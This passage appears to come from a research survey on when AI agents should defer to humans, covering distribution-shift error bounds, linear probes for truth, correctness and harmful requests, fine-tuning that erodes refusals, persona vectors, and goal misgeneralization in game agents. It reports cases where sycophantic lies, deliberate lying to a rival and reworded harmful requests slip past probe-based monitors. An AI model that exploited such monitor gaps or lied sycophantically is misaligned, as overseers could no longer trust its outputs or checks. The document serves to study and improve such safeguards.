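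The bound is also often too loose to use. With a flexible class of classifiers, some pair can agree on all the old data and disagree on all the new data, so D reaches 1 and the bound allows any error rate. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) tighten the bound in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* by considering only the classifier in use. They train a second, linear classifier, called the critic, on the same network's features to agree with the first on old data and disagree with it on new data. If the critic labelled every example correctly, the first classifier's error rate would rise by the rate of disagreement on new data minus the rate on old data. They assume that the true rise is no larger than this.

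Suppose the classifier has a 5 percent error rate on old data, and the critic disagrees with it on 2 percent of old inputs and 30 percent of new ones. The bound is then 5 + (30 − 2) = 33 percent, plus an allowance for sampling error. With 10,000 inputs from each dataset and 99 percent confidence, the allowance is about 3.4 points.

The bound held in nearly all of Rosenfeld and Garg's tests, even when accuracy dropped by up to 70 points. Three earlier methods were accurate on average but tended to overestimate accuracy, and the overestimate grew as true accuracy fell. Rosenfeld and Garg emphasize that no method can bound error under shift without some assumption. Their assumption could fail if the right answers on new data follow a rule too complicated for a linear critic to match.

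### The geometry of familiar data

In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) asked whether the shape of the training classes in feature space could help an engineer choose a model before seeing any new data. They trained networks of several designs on CIFAR-10 with many settings, all reaching 88 to 95 percent test accuracy. They froze each network's features and trained a new linear classifier on them to recognise different classes, such as those of CIFAR-100. The classifier's accuracy measured how useful the features were for the new task.

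Two properties of the familiar classes predicted this accuracy much better than test accuracy on CIFAR-10 did. One was effective dimension, roughly the number of directions in which a class varies that matter for telling it from the others. The other was utility, a number from 0 to 1 that is low when training has compressed the classes inefficiently. Both come from a formula for how many dimensions the network needs to keep its classes separable:

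N = P × D / (U × (1 + 1/R²))

Here P is the number of classes, D their effective dimension, U their utility and R their radius, or spread relative to their centres. N is the smallest number of randomly chosen dimensions in which a straight boundary can separate the classes at least half the time. For two classes with D = 10, U = 0.9 and R = 1, N is 20/1.8, or about 11. Halving D halves N, so a lower dimension makes the training classes easier to separate. But among networks with similar accuracy, those with a lower D transferred worse. Chou and colleagues suggest that these networks had specialised too much in the features that separated their training classes.

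They then tested 20 published network designs, each available in an older version and a newer one with higher ImageNet accuracy. For 14 designs, dimension and utility both predicted better transfer for the same version. Across nine new image tasks, that version transferred better in 92 of 126 comparisons, or 73 percent. The version with higher ImageNet accuracy transferred better only 37 percent of the time.

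The advantage is smaller than it looks, because the geometry pointed to the older version in 13 of the 14 designs. Always choosing the older version would have been right in 85 of the same 126 comparisons, or 67 percent. On the largest vision transformer, the geometry predicted correctly on only one task out of nine. Still, the result fits Krumpl and colleagues' finding that training recipes that raise accuracy can compress features. On corrupted images of familiar classes, accuracy on familiar data was the best predictor, so the geometry seems informative mainly when the classes themselves change.

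### Transfer between languages

Language models offer another test, because they often learn a task mostly in one language and then perform it in others. The idea that transfer depends on similarity is old in psychology. In 1957 and 1987, Roger Shepard argued that the chance that a person treats a new thing like a known one falls exponentially with the distance between the two in that person's mental representation.

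Rakshit, Goldberg and Conklin (2026), in *Similarity All The Way Up*, tested whether models that represent related languages similarly also transfer better. They ran 7,500 sentences in each of 38 Indo-European languages through 12 models and summarized each language by the directions in which its feature vectors pointed. For each model, they built a family tree from the differences between each pair of languages' summaries and compared it with a tree that linguists had derived from shared vocabulary.

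The models recovered much of the real language family tree. One grouped Hindi with Urdu despite their different scripts, although it also wrongly paired Greek with Welsh. Across eight models, two of three measures of how closely a model matched the real tree correlated positively with its accuracy on XNLI, a multilingual test of whether one sentence follows from another.

This is weak evidence that the similarity itself causes transfer. The study covered only eight models, from older families such as BERT and XLM. Models trained on many languages also matched the real tree better than English-only ones, and such training would improve XNLI scores anyway. Because the study compares whole models, its results don't show which languages a given model will handle well.

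*When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026) comes closer to that question by comparing pairs of languages within a model. The researchers put examples of a task in one language into the prompt and tested the model in another. Transfer correlated much more strongly with how close the two languages were in the model's last layer than with their linguistic similarity. The strength of the correlation varied by task and model, so a distance that predicts good transfer in one model may not predict it in another.

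Linguistic similarity still matters for other kinds of transfer. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) found that the internal mechanisms a model uses for grammar in one language work better in another when the two languages have similar structural features. Model size made no significant difference. In machine translation, *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) found that the most important linguistic predictor of transfer was how closely related two languages are by descent.

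### Choosing a model and deciding when to defer

*A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes using accuracy estimates made without labels to choose the best of several models and to judge whether a given model is usable on new data. An agent that must decide whether to defer already has a model and instead needs a decision about a single input.

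Even a perfect estimate of a model's accuracy on a dataset doesn't show which inputs it will get wrong. If an agent knows only that it will be right on 900 of the next 1,000 inputs, it can ask about all of them, which means 900 unnecessary questions, or act on all of them and make 100 mistakes. The measures of Chou and colleagues help even less, because they depend only on the model and its familiar data, so they are the same for every new input.

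The Fréchet distance gives each input a different score, but the score is not very useful. A single vector z has zero covariance, so the formula becomes ‖μ − z‖² + Tr(Σ), where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the training data. Tr(Σ) is the same for every input, so the score ranks inputs only by their Euclidean distance from the training mean. It does not account for the classes or the directions in which the features normally vary.

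An agent could still use accuracy estimates for batches of inputs to adjust how cautious it is. If estimated accuracy on the last thousand inputs had fallen, it could lower its distance threshold and ask for help more often. But it would have to collect the batch first, and by then it might already have acted on an input where a mistake can't be undone.

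## Probes for truth, correctness and harm

A probe is a small classifier that uses a network's feature vectors to predict a property of the network's input or answer. Researchers have trained probes to detect false statements, wrong answers, harmful requests and, in robotics, approaching failures. A probe learns from labelled examples which directions in feature space matter, so it can ignore the irrelevant directions that weaken distance scores. But a direction that made no difference in the training examples may matter elsewhere, so an agent that relies on a probe needs to check whether the probe still works in new situations.

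### How a linear probe works

To train a truth probe, researchers run statements labelled true or false through a language model and record a feature vector h for each one. The model does not change. The probe then computes a weighted sum of the features:

score = θᵀh + b

Here θ contains one weight per feature and b is a constant. A positive score means "true" and a negative score means "false". θ is a direction in feature space, and the score depends only on how far h extends along it.

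*On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses two common methods to find θ. The simpler method subtracts the average vector of the false statements from the average vector of the true ones. The other, logistic regression, turns each score into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), and adjusts the weights until these probabilities fit the labels as well as possible.

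Suppose true statements average (1, 4) and false ones average (−1, 4). The difference is θ = (2, 0), and b = 0 puts the boundary halfway between the two averages. A new statement at (−1, 30) scores −2, the same as an average false statement. If the second feature stayed between 3 and 5 in training, a distance score would flag the new statement as far from the training data, but the probe ignores that feature. Ignoring it helps if the feature only tracks sentence length, but hurts if it shows that the speaker is being sarcastic.

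*How are linear representations learned?* (2026) describes a simple case in which a probe trained to tell squares from circles in red images works on blue images to the extent that the direction from circles to squares is the same for both colours. If that direction is (1, 0) for red shapes and (0.6, 0.8) for blue ones, the probe detects 60 percent of the gap between blue squares and blue circles. If the blue direction is (0, 1), the probe can't tell the blue shapes apart, and if it is (−1, 0), the probe mistakes blue squares for circles and blue circles for squares.

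Truth probes often fail to meet this condition. Liu and colleagues trained one on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Its accuracy was 82.3 percent on TruthfulQA but averaged 54.4 percent on eight other datasets, where guessing would give 50. Asking the model whether an answer was correct gave 63.3 percent on those datasets. When they trained the probe on more than 40 datasets, accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of task rose to about 70 percent. Accuracy stayed high with an average of ten examples per dataset, so the variety of the examples mattered more than their number.

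### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested transfer more systematically in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They collected true and false statements of five kinds: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts about fictional worlds, and ethical judgements. Their main model was Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. Probes trained on one kind of truth had an AUROC above 0.95 on that kind and transferred well to the other four. For example, a probe trained on definitions had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts.

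The same probes failed on sycophantic lying, in which a model gives up its own answer to agree with the user. Ying and colleagues asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked them again with a message from a supposed expert who preferred a particular answer. If the model switched to the expert's answer, they counted the switch as a lie. They compared these cases with ones in which the expert preferred the model's original answer and the model kept it. The probes' AUROC was about 0.55, barely better than guessing. This is a serious gap for an agent that defers when its truth probe detects a falsehood, because users are unlikely to notice an error that agrees with them.

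The probes also failed when the user asked the model to pretend to be dishonest. A true statement violates that request, so Ying and colleagues labelled true statements as lies. A probe trained on these reversed labels had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five ordinary kinds of truth, so it usually ranked true and false statements the wrong way round. We would expect this if the probe had partly learned to track literal truth.

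A probe trained on all the domains together did about as well on each as the best single-domain probe. The model's features therefore contain a direction that works for every domain, although examples from one domain are not enough to find it. But this probe's training data included labelled examples of both unusual kinds of lying, so its success does not show that it would detect a kind missing from that data. Ying and colleagues warn that new kinds may evade even broadly trained probes.

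Training can also move these directions. Probes for ordinary truth detected sycophantic lying with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of two Llama models, which had not yet been trained to act as assistants. In the assistant versions, the AUROC was 0.62 for the 70-billion-parameter model and 0.59 for the 8-billion-parameter one. Ying and colleagues found a similar pattern in Qwen 2.5 models, though only with a stronger penalty on the probe's weights. The directions may lie closer together or farther apart in today's much stronger models, which have had different additional training.

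### A similarity score that explains transfer

Ying and colleagues also asked whether the angle between two probes predicts how well one works on the other's domain. The usual measure, cosine similarity, gives every feature equal weight. Their model's vectors had 8,192 features, but nearly all the variation in the data lay in fewer than 100 directions. Two probes can differ greatly in the remaining directions without giving different answers, because the data hardly vary there.

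Their alternative, Mahalanobis cosine similarity, weights the comparison by Σ, the covariance matrix of the new domain's data:

similarity = w_AᵀΣw_B / (√(w_AᵀΣw_A) × √(w_BᵀΣw_B))

w_A is the old domain's probe, and w_B is a probe trained on the new domain. Despite its name, the measure uses the opposite weighting from Mahalanobis distance, which uses Σ⁻¹.

Suppose two probes have weights w_A = (1, 3) and w_B = (1, −3), and the two features have variances of 9 and 0.01. The plain cosine is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, which suggests that the probes nearly contradict each other. The Mahalanobis cosine is (9 − 0.09)/(9 + 0.09) = 0.98. The Mahalanobis cosine is a better guide because the second feature is almost constant, so the probes rank nearly all inputs in the same order.

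Across pairs of domains, a linear fit on this similarity explained 98 percent of the variation in AUROC (R² = 0.98), compared with 56 percent for plain cosine similarity. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, repeated the test with three models and 24 datasets, which also covered gender classification and general language tasks. R² for this similarity was at least 0.93 in every condition, while R² for plain cosine similarity fell as low as 0.06.

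They also explain why the relation is so close. Let s be the gap between the average scores of true and false statements in the new domain, measured along the old probe and divided by the typical spread within each group. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve, s determines the AUROC. If the groups are also equally large and the new domain's own probe separates them very well, the similarity is s/√(4 + s²).

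| s | AUROC of the old probe | Mahalanobis cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.83 |

Both columns flatten at a similar rate, so plotting one against the other gives nearly a straight line. The line bends or splits when the assumptions fail. R² fell to 0.79 when w_B was computed from the difference of averages instead of logistic regression, and to 0.84 in simulations with groups of very unequal size. Unequal groups are likely in practice because most statements a useful model makes are true.

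The derivation also shows why the similarity is less useful for prediction than its R² of 0.98 suggests. When w_B is the best linear probe for the new domain, the numerator is proportional to the gap between true and false statements along the old probe. The similarity therefore measures how well the old probe separates the new data, as AUROC does. Computing the similarity also requires labelled examples from the new domain, and anyone with those examples can test the old probe directly or use the new one instead.

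Ying and colleagues acknowledge the need for labels and suggest that methods for finding a truth direction without labels might remove that need. The formula can explain why a probe failed on sycophancy. Even if it needed no labels, though, it would have the same limit as an accuracy estimate for a whole dataset, in that an agent could not use it alone to choose which decision to hand over.

### What a truth probe measures

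A probe can also be accurate throughout its training data and still measure something other than truth. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) showed this with a game in which a model receives a secret bit that it should report truthfully to an ally and flip for a rival. The truth and the prescribed answer are always the same in conversations with an ally, so a probe trained only on those conversations could be tracking either. They are always opposites in conversations with a rival, so there the probe's AUROC for truth and its AUROC for the prescribed answer must add up to 1.

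Jayabahu trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model that lied to the rival every time. A probe trained on conversations with the ally had an AUROC for truth of 0.006 on conversations with the rival, while a probe trained on both kinds of conversation had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same feature vectors. The second probe was trained on about twice as many examples, and it may have detected a retained copy of the secret bit, which the prompt stated. The experiment still shows that a failed truth probe is not evidence that the information has disappeared.

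Tests on familiar data did not reveal which probe would fail when the rival replaced the ally. Jayabahu compared two probes in Llama 3.1 8B that were both 100 percent accurate on new conversations with the ally. On the same conversations with the rival, one had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other 0.986.

### Unusual wording

The probes could have failed in all these cases even though the model's features still separated true statements from false ones. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested the features themselves. They altered statements by adding typos or stray punctuation, negating them, translating them, or using the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*. They then trained a new probe on each altered set. If even the new probe could not separate true from false, they concluded that the features no longer distinguished them clearly.

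Their measure of novelty was perplexity, which comes from the model's output probabilities and not from distances between feature vectors. For a text of N tokens (words or pieces of words), it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to token i after reading the ones before it. If a four-word sentence has a probability of 0.5 for every word, its perplexity is 2. If a typo lowers one of those probabilities to 0.005, the perplexity rises to 6.3. Haller and colleagues checked the measure on OLMo, a model with public training data, and found that sentences with higher perplexity contained word sequences that were rarer in those data.

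The tests covered ten models from the OLMo, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. On simple statements in their original wording, probes for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 had an AUROC of at least 0.96. As perplexity rose, the AUROC fell for every type of probe. The largest model showed the steepest decline in one comparison of model families, so greater scale did not prevent the drop.

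The decline was about as steep for questions that the model answered correctly in a standard test. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, the slope was −0.67 for those questions and −0.53 for all MMLU questions. A correct answer to the ordinary wording therefore did not guarantee that the features would still separate true from false when the wording changed. But Haller and colleagues chose these questions by the model's answers in the standard test, so the slopes don't show how often it would have answered the reworded versions correctly.

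Perplexity also predicted the drop in AUROC imperfectly. Translation into French or Spanish did not measurably raise perplexity, but it reduced AUROC more than typos and odd word order did. Some subjects with low perplexity, such as US history, were among the most fragile, while electrical engineering had higher perplexity and was more robust. An agent that asked for help only when perplexity was high would not have asked for help with the translated statements.

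### Correct answers in reasoning models

A probe that predicts whether the model's own answer is right is more useful for deferral than one that detects false statements in general. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained such probes on models that write long chains of reasoning, which often contain several intermediate answers. The researchers cut each chain into pieces that ended in an answer, had another model mark each answer right or wrong, and trained a small network to predict the mark from the last layer's features at the end of the piece. They tested QwQ-32B and five models of various sizes trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1.

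The table gives the AUROC for one of them, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, with the calibration error in brackets. Calibration error is the average gap between the probability a probe assigns to answers being right and how often those answers are right. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, MATH contains competition problems, AIME contains harder ones, and KnowLogic contains logic puzzles.

| Probe trained on | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
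|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 (0.05) | 0.80 (0.08) | 0.69 (0.25) | 0.56 (0.10) |
| MATH | 0.83 (0.04) | 0.84 (0.03) | 0.76 (0.28) | 0.63 (0.08) |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 (0.17) | 0.74 (0.19) | 0.81 (0.31) | 0.67 (0.07) |

The probes transferred well between the two easier sets of mathematics problems but poorly from school mathematics to logic. On AIME, the logic probe ranked right answers above wrong ones as well as a probe trained on AIME did, but its probabilities were off by 31 percentage points on average. An agent that acts alone when its estimated probability of being right exceeds 90 percent needs accurate probabilities as well as a good ranking. If it used the logic probe on AIME, answers above that threshold would be right at a different rate than on the training problems.

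Probes can partly predict whether an answer will be correct before the model gives it. On MATH, a probe predicted correctness with 65 percent accuracy a tenth of the way through the reasoning and 79 percent at the end. Zhang and colleagues used the final probe to stop the model once an answer seemed reliable, which reduced the text it generated by up to 24 percent without lowering accuracy. An agent could use the same signal to decide when to ask for help. It could also try to predict success from the question alone. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) describes earlier probes of this kind that beat chance on trivia but did less well on mathematics.

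*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) notes that a probe can score well across many questions just by recognising the hard ones. Early in the reasoning, the features added little to a baseline that already included question difficulty, although they still helped separate right from wrong answers to the same question. An agent could reasonably defer on hard questions, but it may be able to recognise them without a probe.

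*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found that a baseline using ten properties of the visible answer text matched or beat probes on the model's features. The features added some information in a task designed to exclude such textual clues, where the model had to judge where an ant would end up after a series of moves. On short paths, a probe scored 0.70 and the model's own output scored 0.59. On paths too long for the model to follow, the probe scored 0.58 and the output 0.54, so there was little hidden knowledge for a probe to find.

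### Harmful requests

To behave safely, a model must also recognise requests it should refuse. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to separate harmful from harmless requests in Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The probes were more than 98 percent accurate on new requests from the same datasets. The table shows how three of them performed on other datasets.

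| Model | Harmful training set | Familiar data (%) | Dolly, harmless (%) | HarmBench, harmful (%) | AdvBench, harmful (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | BeaverTailsEval | 100.0 | 79.2 | 16.5 | 21.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 94.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6 | 84.0 | 30.5 | 43.4 |

Across all the models, accuracy fell by 4 to 21 points on the new harmless requests and by 56 to 99 points on the new harmful ones. The Llama 3.1 probe classified more than 99 percent of harmful requests as harmless. These accuracies were measured at a fixed threshold, so a probe may still have ranked harmful requests somewhat higher than harmless ones. But a deployed monitor also uses a fixed threshold, and choosing a better one would require labelled examples of the new requests.

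Wang and colleagues then tested what the probes had learned. A classifier that used only counts of words and short phrases was 84 to 100 percent accurate on familiar data, so the task did not require understanding harm. They also had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of requests while keeping the structure, turning a request for making a bomb into one for making bread. The probes classified only 8 to 37 percent of these cleaned requests as harmless. When the researchers reworded the cleaned requests, accuracy rose to 83 to 100 percent. The probes had relied mainly on phrasing. They had also relied on alarming words, and flagged as harmful 40 to 80 percent of innocent requests such as how to kill a Python process.

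When Wang and colleagues asked three language models directly whether requests were harmful, the models were right at least 96.5 percent of the time, even on the datasets where the probes had failed. The information was available to the models, but the probes had learned an easier pattern. Each probe was trained on only one harmful and one harmless dataset, so more varied examples might have helped, as they did for truth probes.

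### Similarity between training data and safety data

Fine-tuning a model, or training it further for a particular job, can weaken its refusals even when the new data are harmless. If distance in feature space predicted the damage, developers could screen data in advance. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues tested this in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025), using Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They gave each model safety training on examples chosen to be as similar as possible to the later fine-tuning data, chosen to be as different as possible, or chosen at random. They measured similarity as the cosine between the examples' feature vectors. After fine-tuning, they measured the percentage of harmful requests that got an unsafe answer.

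| Model | Safety examples | Later fine-tuning | Most similar (%) | Random (%) | Least similar (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 5,000 | General instructions | 44.7 | 41.3 | 39.7 |
| 7B | 1,000 | General instructions | 48.3 | 56.3 | 45.3 |
| 7B | 5,000 | Harmful answers | 67.0 | 66.7 | 69.7 |
| 13B | 5,000 | Chat summaries | 80.3 | 76.3 | 70.0 |

In most comparisons, safe behaviour survived better when the new data lay farther from the safety examples, the reverse of what one might expect from local generalization. Hsiung and colleagues suggest that safety training on a narrow set of examples is easy to overwrite with similar examples.

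The effect was neither large nor consistent. The order changed in two of the four rows, and the 13-billion-parameter models with the most similar safety data averaged 6 points more unsafe answers even before fine-tuning. The amount of safety data mattered more. With all 7,774 examples, the figure would have been 32.3 percent in the first row and 53.3 percent in the last.

The format of the examples may explain part of the effect. Hsiung and colleagues found that 100 harmless questions asking for lists did more damage than 100 examples chosen for their similarity to harmful ones. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) ranked training examples by their features in the layers most sensitive to safety, and the most damaging ones tended to have long, point-by-point answers. Fine-tuning on the top 1,000 examples clearly shifted a Llama model's features for harmful requests, while fine-tuning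 on the bottom 1,000 barely shifted them.

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that the damage depends on the task, not on similarity. It cites earlier work that found harmful subsets of harmless data by comparing gradients, the changes to a model's weights that each example would cause in training. Examples with very different content can change the weights in the same way. In *Follow the Gradient* (2026), the gradients of insecure code aligned with those of unrelated harmful behaviour that appeared after training on the code, with an AUROC of up to 0.865.

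Gradients also predict only part of the damage that fine-tuning does to safety. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) fine-tuned models on 100 harmless examples. In one test, choosing the examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety training lowered the success rate of harmful requests from 83.0 to 54.2 percent. Screening the data reduced the damage but did not prevent it, because the rest came from ordinary fine-tuning.

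### Trait directions

Another approach is to look for a direction in feature space that corresponds to a trait, such as a tendency to flatter. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, defines a persona vector as the difference between a model's average features when it shows the trait and when it does not. The simpler kind of truth probe uses the same calculation. Developers can monitor how far the features move along this direction during a conversation or after fine-tuning.

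Such directions can be stable during training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that vectors extracted early in a model's training could still strengthen or weaken the trait in the finished assistant. But a direction that changes behaviour when added to the features does not necessarily predict how training will change behaviour.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that the prediction depended on the training method. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on insecure code through a small set of added weights moved its features towards a harmful persona, but training all its weights on the same data did not. In another experiment, pushing the features away from the persona during training raised broad misbehaviour from about 24 to 51 percent. A developer who monitored only movement towards this persona could therefore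 misjudge a model's safety.

In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) compared several ways to predict how training one trait changes others. They trained 24 traits, one at a time, into Qwen3.5-9B, its base version and Nemotron-3-Super-120B. The best predictor was the effect of the same training on the other models, with a rank correlation of 0.71. The average effect of training on all other traits reached 0.58, so much of the change depended little on which trait was trained. Claude Opus 5.5, a much stronger model used only as a forecaster, reached about 0.35. Some effects would be hard to guess. For example, training for cooperation made all three models more willing to help with harmful requests.

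Measured behaviour gave better predictions in a narrower setting. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters to give unsafe advice in one domain, such as medicine, and measured how often they gave unsafe advice in others. For each pair of domains, the two rates approximately followed

Φ⁻¹(new rate) = α + β × Φ⁻¹(familiar rate)

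where Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into the matching position on a standard bell curve. With α = −0.5 and β = 0.5, for example, an unsafe rate of 84 percent in the familiar domain gives 50 percent in the new one, and a rate of 50 percent gives 31. From medical to do-it-yourself advice, the line had an R² of 0.97 across models and training settings.

When Mukherjee and colleagues fitted the lines to all but one model and then predicted the results of the model left out, the median R² was 0.67 for unsafe advice and 0.94 for sycophancy. A developer could use the lines to estimate a new model's behaviour in a known domain without testing it there, if other models had been tested in both domains. The lines also show that unsafe advice spread less when the researchers trained only the last three layers than when they trained only the first three, in 48 of 50 comparisons. Sycophancy spread about equally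 in both cases.

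## Game-playing agents that ask for help

Games allow a direct test of whether a distance measure leads to better decisions. Researchers can let an agent ask for help whenever the measure marks its features as unfamiliar, then count how often it wins. Help from a better player tends to raise the score whenever it comes, so the measure is useful only if the agent does better than it would by asking equally often at random moments.

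### An agent that ignores the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed that an agent can keep its skills in a new situation but apply them to the wrong goal. They trained an agent to play CoinRun, a platform game in which the player jumps over obstacles and avoids monsters to reach a coin. They used reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error to earn reward. During training, the coin was worth 10 points and always lay next to the wall at the far right. When they moved the coin to a random place, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

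In the training levels, going right and going to the coin earned the same reward, so the reward did not train the agent to tell them apart. Placing the coin at random in 2 percent of training levels greatly reduced the problem, but designers can do this only if they know in advance what will change.

Trinh and colleagues tested whether asking for help could make up for an agent learning the wrong goal. They trained a weak agent on levels with the coin at the far right and an expert agent on levels with the coin in random places. The weak agent then played 1,000 levels with the coin moved. Whenever its score for uncertainty or novelty crossed a threshold, the expert chose the action for that one step. The weak agent received no penalty for asking, so the researchers compared methods at the same percentage of steps with help.

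The first experiments used five measures of uncertainty about the next action, such as the probability of the agent's most likely action. With all five, the agent did better than it did without help, and none was significantly better than the others. But the agent asked mostly at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely when it met the coin in the middle of a level. Moving the coin hardly changed how often it asked, which suggests its overall confidence stayed about the same.

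Trinh and colleagues then used Deep SVDD, which scores an input by its distance from the centre of the familiar data. It barely beat the uncertainty measures on raw images, perhaps because the coin fills so few pixels, but did clearly better on the weak agent's penultimate-layer features. However, asking at random did about as well as Deep SVDD on those features, and significantly better than the uncertainty measures. With the feature-based trigger, the agent asked for help throughout the level, but they found no correlation between its requests and the appearance of the coin. The trigger may have beaten the uncertainty measures simply because it spread the requests out.

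Suppose a level takes 100 steps, the agent passes the coin during five of them, and one expert action in those five steps is enough to collect it. An agent that requests help 20 times, always at the wall, gets none near the coin. An agent that requests help at random on 20 percent of steps has a 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 percent, chance of getting it in time. An agent whose trigger detects the misplaced coin would collect it every time with at most five requests.

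### Whether the features represent the coin

To find out how well a trigger could do, Trinh and colleagues trained two policies directly on levels with the coin moved. At every step, each policy chose whether the weak agent or the expert should act. One policy received the game image and the other the weak agent's features. Both did far better than asking at random, and even outperformed the expert playing alone. The table shows how often they asked for help.

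| Input to the policy | Requests with coin present (% of steps) | Requests with coin absent (% of steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Game image | 11.4 | 0 |
| Weak agent's features | 6.1 | 13.4 |

The policy that received images consistently asked for help when the coin appeared in the middle of a level. The policy that received features tended to ask near ledges, whether or not a coin was there. Many of the coins lay on ledges, so asking there was a good strategy for a policy that could not detect coins. Trinh and colleagues infer that the weak agent's features do not represent the coin. If they are right, no distance computed from those features can show that the coin has moved.

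Earlier experiments partly support this inference. Langosco and colleagues' agent had a critic, a part of the network that estimates future reward. Across 950 images, the presence of a coin made no significant difference to the critic's estimates. But the agent missed the coin less often than it would have if the coin had been invisible, so the coin must have had some influence on its actions.

A goal that is missing from the last layers may still be present earlier in the network. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a related agent that had learned to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes to the corner. About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels (grids of feature values) tracked the cheese's location.

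Mini and colleagues replaced the values in these channels with values from another maze. The agent's most likely move at a key junction changed in 40 percent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11 percent when it was in the same place. The network therefore represented the cheese's location and used it, yet the agent still often went to the corner. A probe trained to locate the coin at each layer could show whether the same is true in CoinRun.

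Distances on the map also partly predicted this agent's failures. Mini and colleagues used the distance between the cheese and the corner, and two measures of the distance between the cheese and the junction, to predict which way the agent would go. Their predictions were 82.4 percent accurate, compared with 71.4 percent for always predicting that it would reach the cheese. But they chose these distances knowing that the cheese had moved, and they fitted the prediction to mazes where they had already seen what the agent did.

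### The same comparison in 19 environments

Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to 19 environments in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*. Their benchmark, YRC-Bench (for "yield and request control"), contains three grid puzzles, 11 video games and five simulated robot-arm tasks. They compared 23 methods and evaluated more than 2,600 policies. An agent had to decide when to hand control to an expert in unfamiliar tasks, without having practised on those tasks or worked with that expert.

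YRC-Bench charges for help. Each step on which the expert acts costs

α × R̄

where R̄ is the expert's average reward per step and α is a price between 0 and 1. Suppose the expert earns 8 points in 40 steps, so R̄ is 0.2. At α = 0.5, a request costs 0.1 points. An agent that always asks gets 8 − 4 = 4 points, while one that asks ten times and earns 7 gets 7 − 1 = 6. At α = 1, they get 0 and 5. The final score is the area under the curve of net reward against α, so a method has to do well both when help is cheap and when it is expensive.

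To choose thresholds without using the test tasks, Danesh and colleagues simulated asking for help on the training tasks, with the fully trained agent as the expert and a less-trained version as the agent. Methods tuned this way, including asking at random at a tuned rate, scored best in 14 of the 19 environments. In the other five, a fixed rule scored best, such as always asking or tossing a coin at every step to decide whether to ask.

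No method was best in more than three environments, and tuned random asking beat more sophisticated methods in several. Scores based on the agent's outputs, such as the probability of its top action, significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19 environments, with the largest gaps in the video games and robot tasks. But Deep SVDD with the agent's hidden features and action probabilities as inputs came close to the best achievable score in LavaGap, a grid puzzle where stepping into lava ends the game. The observations in these grid puzzles are small and simple, so the features probably keep most of the relevant information.

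As in CoinRun, the researchers also trained policies on the test tasks. In 15 of the 19 environments, these policies did better when their input included the raw observations than when they received only the agent's hidden features or outputs. The same may not hold for a novelty detector. In CoinRun, the trained policy could learn from the images that the coin mattered, whereas Deep SVDD learned only from familiar images and did worse with them than with the agent's hidden features.

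Danesh and colleagues also tested whether better thresholds would help by choosing them on the real test tasks. This helped in CoinRun and one other game but made little difference in most environments. Replacing the methods with policies trained on the test tasks brought substantial gains in 10 of the 19 environments. They conclude that comparing a single score with a threshold is too simple a rule. The trained policies' advantage was clearest in the robot tasks, where even the weakest of them beat every ordinary method. On one packing task, the weakest trained policy scored 0.83 and the best ordinary method 0.73. On the other four tasks, the trained policies were ahead by about 21 to 40 percent.

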